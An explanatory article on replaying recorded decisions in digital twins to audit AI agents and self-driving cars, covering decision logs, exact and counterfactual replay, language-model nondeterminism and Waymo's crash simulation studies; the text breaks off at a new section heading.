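# Replaying decisions in digital twins to audit autonomous systems

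## What a digital twin is and what it means to replay a decision

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system, such as an aircraft engine, a hospital patient or a company's purchasing process. Data from the real system keep the model up to date, and the model can simulate how the system would respond to an action. Much of the early work was in aerospace, where engineers used twins to monitor airframes and engines and to plan maintenance. Auditors and developers of autonomous systems now also use twins to replay decisions. They run a decision that a system made again inside the model and check whether it comes out the same, what a different choice would have led to, or how a revised version of the system would have handled the case.

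### Twins, shadows and simulators

Definitions of a digital twin vary from field to field. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines it as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, is continually updated with data from that system, predicts beyond the available data, and informs decisions. The link must run both ways, so the model's results also feed back to change the system or the way people observe it.

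An ordinary simulator has no such link. A training simulator for an airliner represents a type of aircraft, and it doesn't change when one aircraft in the fleet lands hard. A twin of that aircraft would use the landing data to update its estimate of the undercarriage's condition.

Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature into digital models, shadows and twins according to whether data pass automatically between the physical object and its digital counterpart. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains the categories with a car. A design drawing of the car is a digital model, because no data pass automatically in either direction. The dashboard display of speed and mileage is a digital shadow, because it updates automatically from the car but changing it would have no effect on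 the car. It would be a twin only if data also flowed automatically back to the car. By this standard, Kritzinger and colleagues found few twins in manufacturing research, and more models and shadows.

Many people still call a system with one-way data flow a "twin". *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) sets out the same categories and says that, for security reasons, its model is highly unlikely ever to control the real system, but still calls it a twin. One-way flow is also typical of nuclear sites isolated from outside networks, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026). There are also intermediate cases. The National Academies accept a return path that runs through a human decision-maker, and the survey *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) places "human-supervised" and "human-actuated" twins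 between the shadow and the fully autonomous twin.

An auditor doesn't need the return path from the twin to the real system, and would want it disconnected when replaying a purchase so that the replay doesn't order the goods again. The auditor does need a model that can simulate what would have happened after a different action, because a dashboard only shows the system's actual state. A one-way model that can do this is enough, since people can read its findings and apply them to the real system.

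The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), allows a twin's target to be physical or digital and includes processes among its examples of entities, so a purchasing process can have a twin, as a turbine can. The standard specifies synchronisation at "an appropriate rate", and the UK foreword in BSI's *Digital twin* (2023) adds that the right frequency depends on the use. In a replay, the twin has to match its target at the moment of the decision, because an error there carries into everything that follows.

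### Where the idea came from

The practice is older than the term "digital twin". *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces it to NASA in the 1960s and to the simulations that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home. It dates the concept to a 2002 presentation by Michael Grieves at the University of Michigan on managing a product from design to disposal. According to the National Academies, the term emerged around 2010 during technology planning at NASA that John Vickers co-led. Weather forecasters had long been doing something similar, called data assimilation, in which they correct a numerical model with new observations.

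In AI governance, the idea became a design pattern, a reusable solution to a recurring engineering problem. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes it in *RAI Digital Twin*, where RAI stands for "responsible AI". Two earlier collections, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), called it the "ethical digital twin". Before release, developers run the AI system in simulation to look for ethical risks that would be dangerous or expensive to discover in the world. Once the system is in service, the twin can also take in real-time data and assess the system's behaviour, to give warning before a harmful decision takes effect. CSIRO suggests pairing the twin with a switch that turns off the AI component. It acknowledges that a twin costs money to run and that no simulation fully represents a changing world.

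The pattern is vague about what the twin represents. CSIRO describes a twin of the AI system, but the products it lists as known uses (NVIDIA DRIVE Sim, rfPro and AirSim) are driving and drone simulators, which model the system's surroundings. Re-running the AI system requires only its code, model and settings, whereas working out how its surroundings would have responded requires a model of everything else, which is usually much harder to get right.

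### One purchase and the record it leaves

*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a software agent handles purchase requests. Request PR-2048 is for a time-sensitive component from supplier S-17. The agent retrieves version 12 of the evidence on the supplier, applies version 7 of the purchasing rules, and checks a sum of 80,000 with a budget tool, which returns "sufficient". The agent recommends approval, an authorised manager confirms it, and the purchasing system issues the order.

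The *state* is everything that bears on the decision, including the money actually in the budget, the supplier's actual condition, the rules in force, who may sign, and whether the budget tool is working. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. The two can differ. If someone issued an alert about the supplier this morning but the agent's copy of the file is from yesterday, the alert is part of the state but not of the observation.

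An *action* is whatever the agent can do next, such as querying a tool, recommending approval or escalating to a person. The *decision policy* is the rule, program or trained model that turns observations into actions. Here it might be a language model together with its instructions and the code around it. (The company's purchasing policy is something else, a document that the agent consults, and so a part of the state.)

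The *decision log* is the time-stamped record of what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, write such a record as an alternating sequence:

X₀, A₁, X₁(A₁), A₂, X₂(A₁, A₂), …

X₀ is what could be observed before the first action, A₁ is the first action, and X₁(A₁) is the observation after it. The brackets show that this observation depends on the action taken. If A₁ was "approve", the log contains X₁(approve). Even a complete log could not contain X₁(escalate), because nobody escalated.

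A log can also omit things that did happen. Pang and colleagues compare two runs that both end in "APPROVE". In one, the agent reads a current supplier alert, gets a successful budget response and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is stale, the budget call times out, and an informal override produces the approval. A log of final answers would make the two runs look identical. In one of their tests, 40 cases contained a tool timeout that the recorded structure did not represent, and a detector that used only that structure classified all 40 as benign.

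This is why proposals for auditing agents require such detailed records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would have developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected.

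### Three kinds of replay

A *faithful replay* holds everything fixed. The auditor loads PR-2048 with the same supplier evidence, the same rules and the budget tool's recorded answer, runs the same model with the same settings, and sees whether the agent recommends approval again. This tests whether the log accounts for the decision. If the agent now escalates, either the log lacks something that mattered or the agent varies under identical inputs, and the auditor has to find out which. A match doesn't show that the decision was sound, because an agent that approved based on a stale alert will probably do so again.

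Replaying a decision requires a definition of "the same decision". Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined repeated runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. On 50 data-repair cases with three runs each, one configuration, built on the model Claude Sonnet 4, reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases but called its tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, which concerned a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one recorded a call to the tool that escalates to a human. An auditor who compared only the final labels would miss this difference, even though it may be the important one.

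Calling the same service again months later is not enough to replay a decision, because providers change the models they host. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) therefore treats a later run as a new experiment, not a reproduction. A replay needs a replay contract, which is a declared list of what the replay holds fixed, substitutes or leaves open.

A *counterfactual replay* keeps everything up to a chosen moment fixed, changes one thing, and continues the run from there. Auditors use it to find out what difference that one thing made. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame an agent's failure on something in its history without such evidence. Someone who reads a finished transcript can see that an error came before the failure, but not whether the error caused it.

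An auditor can change either the agent's inputs or its outputs, and the two kinds of change require very different things of the twin. Pang and colleagues change an input by adding a regional risk alert about the supplier to PR-2048. The purchasing rules stay at version 7, but the high-risk condition now triggers their escalation clause, and the replayed agent escalates. They also describe replacing the successful budget check with a timeout to see whether the agent falls back on a human as it should. For input changes like these, the auditor needs little more than a working copy of the agent.

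An auditor can also change the action and ask what would have happened if the agent had refused the order, such as whether the part would have arrived late from another supplier or a production line would have stopped. Re-running the agent can't show this. The twin has to simulate the suppliers, the stock and the factory to estimate X₁(refuse), which isn't in the log because the agent didn't refuse.

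A *policy test* keeps the situations and replaces the decision policy. It checks whether a system that is not yet in service would stay within the rules if it were allowed to act. In the purchasing case, Pang and colleagues removed the manager's authority and found that the request hung, because the process required a review and named no alternative reviewer. The proposed repair adds a bounded rule for an alternate approver. The repaired process must go through the full set of scenarios before release. Their release rule requires that it pass every declared constraint and every critical scenario, that no critical case is unresolved, and that the twin is fresh enough. A separate authorisation must follow.

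CSIRO's pre-release simulation is a policy test in this sense. Such tests can start from recorded situations, but once the new policy acts differently from the old one, the rest of the log reflects an action the new policy did not take. The twin then has to simulate what happens next.

### Three views and five questions

How much a replay proves is disputed. One view is that the auditor should only re-run the record exactly, because an exact re-run concerns what the system actually did and others can repeat it from the same materials. Another is that the auditor must also simulate alternatives in the best twin available, because an exact re-run leaves out what people most want to learn after a bad decision, which is whether the system could have done better. Cornish and colleagues show that auditors cannot use operating records to certify that a twin is right about actions nobody took unless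 they add strong assumptions, such as that no unrecorded factor (like a manager's phone call to the supplier) influenced both the action and the outcome. Auditors can still use the records to find where a twin is wrong, and a third view, based on this result, is that they should use them for that.

Five questions divide the three views:

1. Does the replay start from the state the system faced? To re-run the agent, an auditor needs the inputs it received. To simulate the alternatives, the auditor needs the rest of the state as well, including things that nobody logged.
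2. Would the rest of the world have behaved the same way? Had the agent refused PR-2048, the supplier might have cut its price, or sold the part to someone else. An exact re-run never has to deal with this.
3. Was a compliant alternative available? That means an action, or a sequence of them, that the rules allowed and that the agent could have chosen with the information and time it had. It is easy to find a better choice afterwards by using facts the agent never received.
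4. Do tests in a twin predict behaviour after deployment? Most of the value of a policy test hangs on this.
5. Can an outside auditor rely on a twin run by the operator? The company under audit may well own the log, the agent and the simulator.

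## The case for re-running the recorded decision exactly

The case for re-running a recorded decision exactly is that an audit must first establish what the agent saw, which rule it applied and who authorised the act. Every later judgement, such as whether the agent should have approved an order, depends on these facts. An auditor can establish them without guessing how a supplier would have reacted to a refusal. For example, if the approving manager's authority had expired, that finding holds whatever a simulator predicts about the alternatives.

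The final answer doesn't reveal these three points. Pang and colleagues' two purchase approvals, one of them based on a stale alert, have the same label but differ on all three. Agents built on language models often reach the same decision in different ways. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran 100 synthetic compliance and data-repair cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, about 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for their case, but only 52% and 45% followed the most common sequence of tool calls when the comparison included each call's inputs and outputs.

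In one of these cases, all three Sonnet runs called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But one run worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. The comparison also counts a reworded explanation as a different path, so some of the measured variation matters less than this. An auditor needs to tell harmless differences from serious ones, and Pang and colleagues built DNative-Twin to do that.

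### How DNative-Twin records a decision

DNative-Twin stores decisions in a graph whose nodes include purchase requests, pieces of evidence, versions of rules, tool calls, people with roles, and outcomes. Typed arrows show how the nodes relate. For example, a tool call is linked to the agent that made it, the request it concerned, the evidence it used and the result it produced. To reconstruct a decision, the software starts from the event that ended it and follows the arrows backwards. It keeps whatever fed into the decision and leaves out records that share only a case number with it.

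The graph distinguishes three properties of a rule or piece of evidence that people often confuse. It is *traceable* if the record shows its source and version, *valid* if it was in force at the time, and *applicable* if it covers the case. For example, a purchasing rule for small orders can be current but not apply to a large order. If a condition written in ordinary language can't be turned into an explicit check, the system sends it to a reviewer instead of assuming that the rule applies.

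The graph stores an agent's recommendation, such as "approve", and the act that gives it effect as separate nodes. To record a *commitment*, the graph must also contain an authorised actor who adopted or modified the recommendation, and a grant of authority that was valid at the time and covered that kind of decision. If the actor rejects the recommendation, the graph records a review but no commitment. In full automation, the authorised actor is a machine that someone granted authority in advance. A log that stores the agent's output directly as an approved order does not meet these requirements, even if it is otherwise accurate.

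Pang and colleagues call a commitment *reconstructable* if three conditions hold:

- Following the arrows backwards leads to the request, some evidence, a rule or other item of knowledge, an agent or tool call, an authorised actor and a grant of authority.
- The graph contains an outcome, or a note that the outcome is still pending.
- Every declared constraint on timing, versions, applicability and permitted paths holds.

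A missing item is a *capture failure*, a fault in the record, while a recorded path that breaks a constraint is a *mechanism failure*, a fault in the decision process. An auditor who confuses the two might blame an agent for skipping a check that it ran but nobody logged.

### From an isolated copy to a verdict

To replay the decision, DNative-Twin copies the relevant state into an isolated twin, which has no authority to act outside itself. The replay contract then states the conditions:

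C = (b, t_cut, K, P, A, T, H, Θ, Ω)

Here b is the request and t_cut is when the copy of the state stops. K is the knowledge, P the rules, H the authorised actors, A the agents, T the tools, Θ the remaining execution settings and Ω the environment. If the replay comes out differently, anything the contract leaves open or substitutes could explain the difference.

Tool calls are the main thing that needs a substitute, and DNative-Twin has three ways to handle one. Take the budget check in PR-2048:

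- The twin can reuse the recorded reply, "sufficient". This tests whether the agent does the same thing when it receives the same information.
- It can run a read-only copy of the budget tool on the state in the twin. If someone has since spent the money, the copy will report that, and the replay shows how the agent behaves under the budget as it now stands.
- It can use a stub, a stand-in that returns a declared result such as a timeout. This tests how the agent handles that result, with no risk to the real system.

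Only the first of these is a faithful replay. In Pang and colleagues' tests, all three gave the same answer when nothing had changed since the original run. After a change to the budget or the supplier, the recorded reply still gave the old answer, while the read-only copy gave the new one. An auditor who reports that "the replay approved the order" therefore has to say which of the three the replay used.

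The software then compares the replayed path with the original and lists the nodes, links, attributes and paths that differ. It treats two runs as *governance-equivalent* if they match in their required evidence, applicable rules, line of authority, critical checks, type of commitment and constraints on the outcome. Fetching two independent documents in a different order changes none of these. Each difference gets one of four verdicts:

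- *Unresolved*: the available evidence is too thin to support any other verdict.
- *Critical*: the difference breaks a mandatory requirement on authority, isolation, evidence or review.
- *Material*: the difference changes something else that matters to governance, such as which rules apply.
- *Benign*: the two runs are governance-equivalent.

Frequency doesn't count. If nine replays out of ten skip a mandatory escalation, the tenth is still the valid one.

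When a replay exposes a fault, the developers can revise the process and test it again. The revised process must satisfy the constraints, pass the critical scenarios, and keep its rate of material differences below a set maximum and its rate of governance-equivalent replays above a set minimum. The review reopens if a new incident or a change to a tool or rule undermines one of the release conditions.

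### Replaying PR-2048

In the original run, the manager approved the order under a grant of authority, AG-44. The baseline replay reuses the recorded budget reply and should end in approval again. It should also use the same supplier evidence, version of the rules and grant of authority, and include the manager's review. If the replay approved the order without the required review, the result would match the original label, but the verdict would still be critical.

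The comparison becomes more useful when the auditor changes a condition. When the added supplier alert makes the agent escalate, the list of differences links the escalation to the alert and the clause the alert activated, so the auditor can see that the agent changed its answer for the right reason. When the request stalls because there is no authorised manager, the comparison shows that the path stops where an alternative grant should be. An ordinary call log would show only that the request had stalled.

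As a constructed example, PR-2048 gives no idea of how often such faults occur in real purchasing.

### What the experiments found

Real business logs can supply the graph's basic structure. In a public purchasing log with 9,543 objects, all 3,371 commitments that Pang and colleagues could assess passed the checks for reconstructability and for keeping recommendations separate. But the public logs contain no prompts, grants of authority or machine-readable rules, so the researchers added these fields themselves. When they removed the added rules from a sample of 5,000 travel-permit cases, the score for tracing decisions to a rule fell from 1.0 to 0. A company that wanted this kind of audit would have to record much more than its systems do now.

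Another test used 42 changes that should have altered the decision path and 27 that shouldn't have. The detector flagged 36 of the 42 and none of the 27. In all six misses, the sum changed from 50,000 to 50,001. The rule changed at 50,000, but the detector's alert level was 55,000. That setting was too loose, which matters because many purchasing rules take effect at thresholds.

The most informative experiment used 300 cases, made by injecting faults and harmless changes into 30 real travel-permit records. In 90 of them the correct verdict was "unresolved". Pang and colleagues measured recall, the share of these 90 that the software marked as unresolved, while giving it more and more information:

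| Information available | Unresolved cases found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Graph and tool state from the replay contract | 60 of 90 | 0.667 |
| Graph, tool state and verification results | 90 of 90 | 1.0 |

With the graph alone, the software labeled all 90 benign. As with the 40 tool timeouts in the earlier test, the graph contained no trace of what had gone wrong. This failure is dangerous because the auditor gets a clean report when the question should have stayed open.

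The perfect score in the last row shows that verification results are useful, but not whether a working system could obtain them, because the researchers injected the results along with the faults. The 300 cases also didn't test the critical verdict, which matters most to an auditor. The critical scenario needed a sum above 50,000, and none of the 30 records had one, so the researchers excluded those cases.

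In a demonstration of a repair, a process with no fallback for a budget timeout failed the release check, and a version with a limited escalation rule passed. Unresolved critical cases fell from six to zero. The demonstration covered four of the eight release conditions. The omitted conditions included the freshness of the twin and the full set of critical scenarios.

### Why a language model doesn't repeat itself

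Exact re-running is difficult if the agent contains a language model, because the model can return different outputs for the same input. Pang and colleagues sent the same cases to outside models five times each. The exact-repeat rate was 0.70 for DeepSeek on 20 cases, 0.87 for DeepSeek on 100 cases and 0.96 for Kimi on the same 100. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Such rates also depend on the number of repeats. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only about 43%.

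Some of this variation is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a "temperature" of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of hosted models still varies at this setting.

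Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request runs in a different batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the difference comes only from how the calculations are grouped, not from what the other customers wrote. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks.

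*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested a second cause without batching, by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, in 80 episodes of multi-step tool use. Servers usually save the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when the next request starts the same way. With this reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten configurations. With it on, a request that used saved calculations could get a different answer from one computed afresh. For Qwen2.5-7B on one popular server program, the two answers differed in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits.

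When the researchers restored the saved calculations to the same state, each route repeated exactly. The variation in these tests therefore came from the state of those calculations, which the request didn't contain and the server didn't reset. This supports exact re-running, because it means a complete enough record can make the model repeatable, but the record has to include that state as well as the request. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the differences had no detectable effect on average accuracy. But an auditor is usually asking about one decision, and in an agent, one changed token can alter a tool call and everything after it.

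Operators can make a model's outputs repeatable if they accept slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a mode that makes results independent of the batch, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. *LLM-42* proposes using determinism only where it matters, and lists safety audits among those uses. Operators who want an exact replay need to choose the deterministic mode before an incident happens. If the original decision ran in the ordinary mode, a deterministic re-run will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one under audit.

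### Serving replies from the record

The usual workaround is to avoid calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that logs every request to a model or tool together with its reply. During a replay, the software computes a fingerprint of each new request, looks for a match in the log, and returns the recorded reply. In *strict* mode, it compares the replay with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. In *permissive* mode, it makes a fresh call when a request has changed. A component with a hidden clock read will pass in permissive mode but fail in strict mode. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric is strict when it substitutes recorded replies, ending the replay with an error if anything diverges.

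An exact replay reuses the model's recorded reply, so it tests everything around the model by checking whether that reply, with the same evidence and the same version of the rules, leads the operator's code to the same action. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which rule applied and who authorised the action. But it can't show whether the model would give the same reply again, and repeated live runs are the only direct evidence of whether the agent would approve the same order tomorrow.

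*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In *cut-point replay*, the developer picks some of these points to run live with new code, and the software serves the rest from the recording. The aim is to turn an incident into a test that a proposed fix has to pass.

One of the six incidents concerns a request to sell about $1,000 of stock. The agent's order tool treated the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The cut-point test takes the model's first reply from the record and runs the tool on it, so the tool receives exactly the order that caused the bad sale. The old code makes the sale again and fails the test, while a version that caps the value of an order blocks the sale and passes. If the test had also taken the tool's reply from the record, it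 would have returned the bad sale regardless of the code, and no fix could have passed.

Chawla and Koul checked this by planting 192 small faults in the repaired tools. Cut-point tests caught 51 of them, and tests that served everything from the record caught none. Most of the faults that cut-point tests missed made no difference on the recorded input, and none let the original unsafe action happen again. That is a fair result for a test based on a single incident, but it also means the test covers little beyond that incident.

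Chronicle has less overhead than DNative-Twin but checks less. Recording adds about 23 microseconds at each point, and a test checks one assertion, such as whether the cap blocked the trade, whereas DNative-Twin checks the whole line of evidence and authority. Chronicle's evidence is also limited to six incidents of three steps each, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together. Simulated models stood in for real ones, so the perfect repetition over 20 runs shows that the playback works but provides no evidence about a live model. The software detects when a recorded step happens more or fewer times than before, but it can miss a change of order or a tool's unrecorded reads of a clock or database.

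In the stock example, the record covers the replay only until the cap blocks the sale. The model then receives a refusal that it never received in the original run. The log contains no model response to that refusal, so Chronicle has to run the model's next step live.

### Checking the replay against the original

A replay can seem to have restored the original conditions when it hasn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. They used a fixed script in place of a model, and some tools failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers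 saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

An auditor who compared the replays only with each other would have seen perfect agreement and drawn the wrong conclusion. Comparing final results wouldn't have helped, since the final grade was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who relies on a replay to publish a measured rate of agreement with the original run. No such rate was reported for any of the existing agent-replay methods they discuss. In physical systems, sensor data can also arrive late or never.

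Gaps in the log can go undetected in the same way. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and then every tool call. The repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because every record was missing the same thing. Comparing the records with a second log, which the software wrote as each call finished, revealed every deletion. But the same program produced both logs, so a call missing from both would still have gone unnoticed.

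Even a replay that matches the original perfectly may only repeat a mistake. *DFAH-Bench* reports a test of two automated judges that decide whether a banking agent may act. One judge gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time and the other 93.1%, but the more consistent judge matched the written rules in only 54.5% of its decisions, compared with 82.6% for the other. Defenders of exact re-running can accept this, because the replay establishes what the system does and the auditor then compares that with the rules, as DNative-Twin does with its declared constraints. The comparison works only as far as someone has stated the rules precisely enough to check.

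Even people who mainly want to know what a different action would have achieved need the exact re-run as a baseline. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times each, with nothing changed. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, so a run that succeeds after a fix might have succeeded without it. In one case that had originally failed, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. In an unchanged re-run, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general weather patterns because they still couldn't find the data.

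Holding the early part of a run fixed reduces this problem. When Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded steps before a failure and ran only the rest live, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete re-runs. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three steps, and about 26 when it reused nine or more.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the exact re-run as a control. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitute a different action and let the agent continue five times. They also do this with the agent's original action, and score the substitute by the difference between the two success rates. They excluded any failure where the agent succeeded in more than 20% of the replays with its original action. In the 62 failures they kept, it succeeded in 3.5% of those replays on average,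 so a lucky success was unlikely to be mistaken for a repair.

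## The case for simulating what else could have been done

An exact re-run can't show whether a better decision was available. As *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out, a real driving record holds only one outcome per episode, so nobody observes what would have happened under a different action. An investigator who concludes that a car should have braked earlier is therefore already making a claim about an event that didn't happen. Supporters of simulation want that claim worked out in a model that others can inspect and challenge, instead of in the investigator's head.

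Real-world evidence accumulates too slowly when the harm is rare. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that a self-driving system would need to drive more than 10 billion miles on US roads before its record could show how well it prevents fatal collisions. In a simulator, researchers can safely run thousands of such collisions that they could not stage with real people.

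Simulation also lets developers reuse an incident. They can find out what the old software would have done if nobody had stepped in, and then test the next version in the same situation. Once the new software does something different, as when the cap blocked the sale in Chronicle's stock-trading test, a recording alone can't show what would happen next, but a simulator can continue from that point.

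Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has published studies of this kind since 2020. They use three designs, each relying less on recorded events and more on constructed ones than the last.

### The seconds after a safety driver takes over

When Waymo tests its software on public roads, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and can take over at any time. This makes testing safer, but after a takeover the log shows only what the human did. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what the software would have done instead. Their data from the Phoenix area covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

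The simulation starts at the moment of the takeover. It gives the driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, and works out the path the software would have taken. It then checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded paths of other road users.

An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a collision, because the other road users' recorded movements were responses to the safety driver. Schwall and colleagues describe a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it. When paths overlap like this, the researchers replace the other road user's recorded path with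 a model of how a person responds to an emergency. The simulated driver brakes or swerves after a realistic delay, within human limits.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but 27 did. The cars also had 20 real contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Two of the 20 would have been worse without the takeover, so the researchers counted the simulated version of those two. That made 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

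| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Judging by the actual contacts alone, the main problem seems to have been other cars running into the back of Waymo's. Angled collisions, which make up about a quarter of fatal collisions on comparable US roads, barely appear in that record because the safety drivers prevented nearly all of them. In four of the simulated angled collisions, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The safety driver took over each time, but in the simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag also happened only in simulation.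 An auditor who looked only at real events would have missed most of the situations that the software still had trouble with.

The simulated counts depend on the model of the other drivers, which Waymo built and fitted to data on human crashes and near-crashes. The model produces one response for each situation, although real drivers vary. The researchers also had to use judgement. In the head-on case, where a car was coming the wrong way late at night, they assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react. The simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If they had assumed an alert driver, there might have been no collision. Schwall and colleagues describe such results as informative but not definitive, and expect that better models may change some of them. In the method's favour, it predicts only a few seconds and starts from a state that the car's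 sensors recorded.

They ran the software version that was in the car at the time. A later version would probably have done better, but its developers had already learned from these same takeovers, so they thought reporting its results could mislead. This is a drawback of reusing incidents. An incident is good evidence about the software that was running at the time and a useful test for the next version. But once developers have tuned the software to pass that test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will handle new situations.

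### Replacing one driver in a fatal crash

None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries, so they provide little evidence about severe crashes. To study those, Scanlon and colleagues collected the fatal collisions involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated them with Waymo's software replacing one driver at a time.

There were 107 such collisions, and the researchers obtained usable records for 91. An outside engineering firm reconstructed those 91 crashes from police reports, diagrams, photographs, witness statements and, where available, vehicle data recorders. The firm didn't know that the client was Waymo or that anyone planned to simulate a self-driving car, so it had no reason to make the crashes easier for one to handle. It produced one account of how everyone had moved in each crash.

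The researchers excluded road users whom Waymo's minivan couldn't replace, such as motorcyclists and truck drivers, and roads outside its operating limits. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. Of these drivers, 52 were *initiators*, who made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. The other 39 were *responders*, who had to react to someone else's move. The labels don't assign legal fault.

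Waymo describes its simulation platform as a digital twin of the real driving environment. It contains a three-dimensional map that Waymo's test vehicles made by driving through the area. It also simulates the car's sensors, including their range, field of view and delays, and runs the same driving software as the cars on the road.

Replacing the original driver with Waymo's software changes the timing. If the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit, the software, which keeps to the limit, would reach the intersection later from the same starting point and might miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore worked out the path the Waymo car would take if the other car weren't there, and adjusted its start so that the two would collide unless the software acted to prevent it. The Waymo car started far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other vehicle. Where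 the original driver had run a red light, the researchers used an artificial green light to set up the timing, then switched it back to red for the actual run.

If the original driver had kept to the speed limit that day, there might have been no crash. The aligned simulation shows how the software would handle the same kind of conflict, rather than exactly what would have happened in Chandler. This makes it a harder and more useful test of the software.

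When the software replaced the initiator, it avoided all 52 collisions and never had to brake or steer hard. It stopped at red lights, waited for a gap before turning and stayed in its lane. When it replaced the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions (82%), 20 of them without needing an emergency manoeuvre. It made four others less severe and made no difference to the remaining three, in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

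All four of the less severe collisions involved a vehicle turning left across the software's path at the last moment. The benefit varied a lot. The estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one collision and from 11% to 0.7% in another.

The perfect score for initiators shows only that the software doesn't repeat human errors its developers designed it to avoid, such as speeding through a red light or drifting off the road. It can't reveal errors that only a machine would make, which Scanlon and colleagues say take other methods to find. The responder results are more informative, because following every rule doesn't stop other people from breaking them.

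Those results depend on the assumption that the other party never brakes or swerves, even if the real person did. Scanlon and colleagues consider this conservative, because drivers often try to avoid a crash at the last moment. But the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, which may have made some cases too easy, because that traffic could have blocked the sensors' view or the space for a swerve.

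The researchers ran each case five times and reported the worst result. No case ended in a crash on some runs but not others. But all five runs started from the same reconstruction, so their agreement can't show that the reconstruction was right, just as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored snapshots agreed with one another but differed from the original run. The researchers acknowledge that the software narrowly avoided some intersection crashes, and that slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome.

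### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

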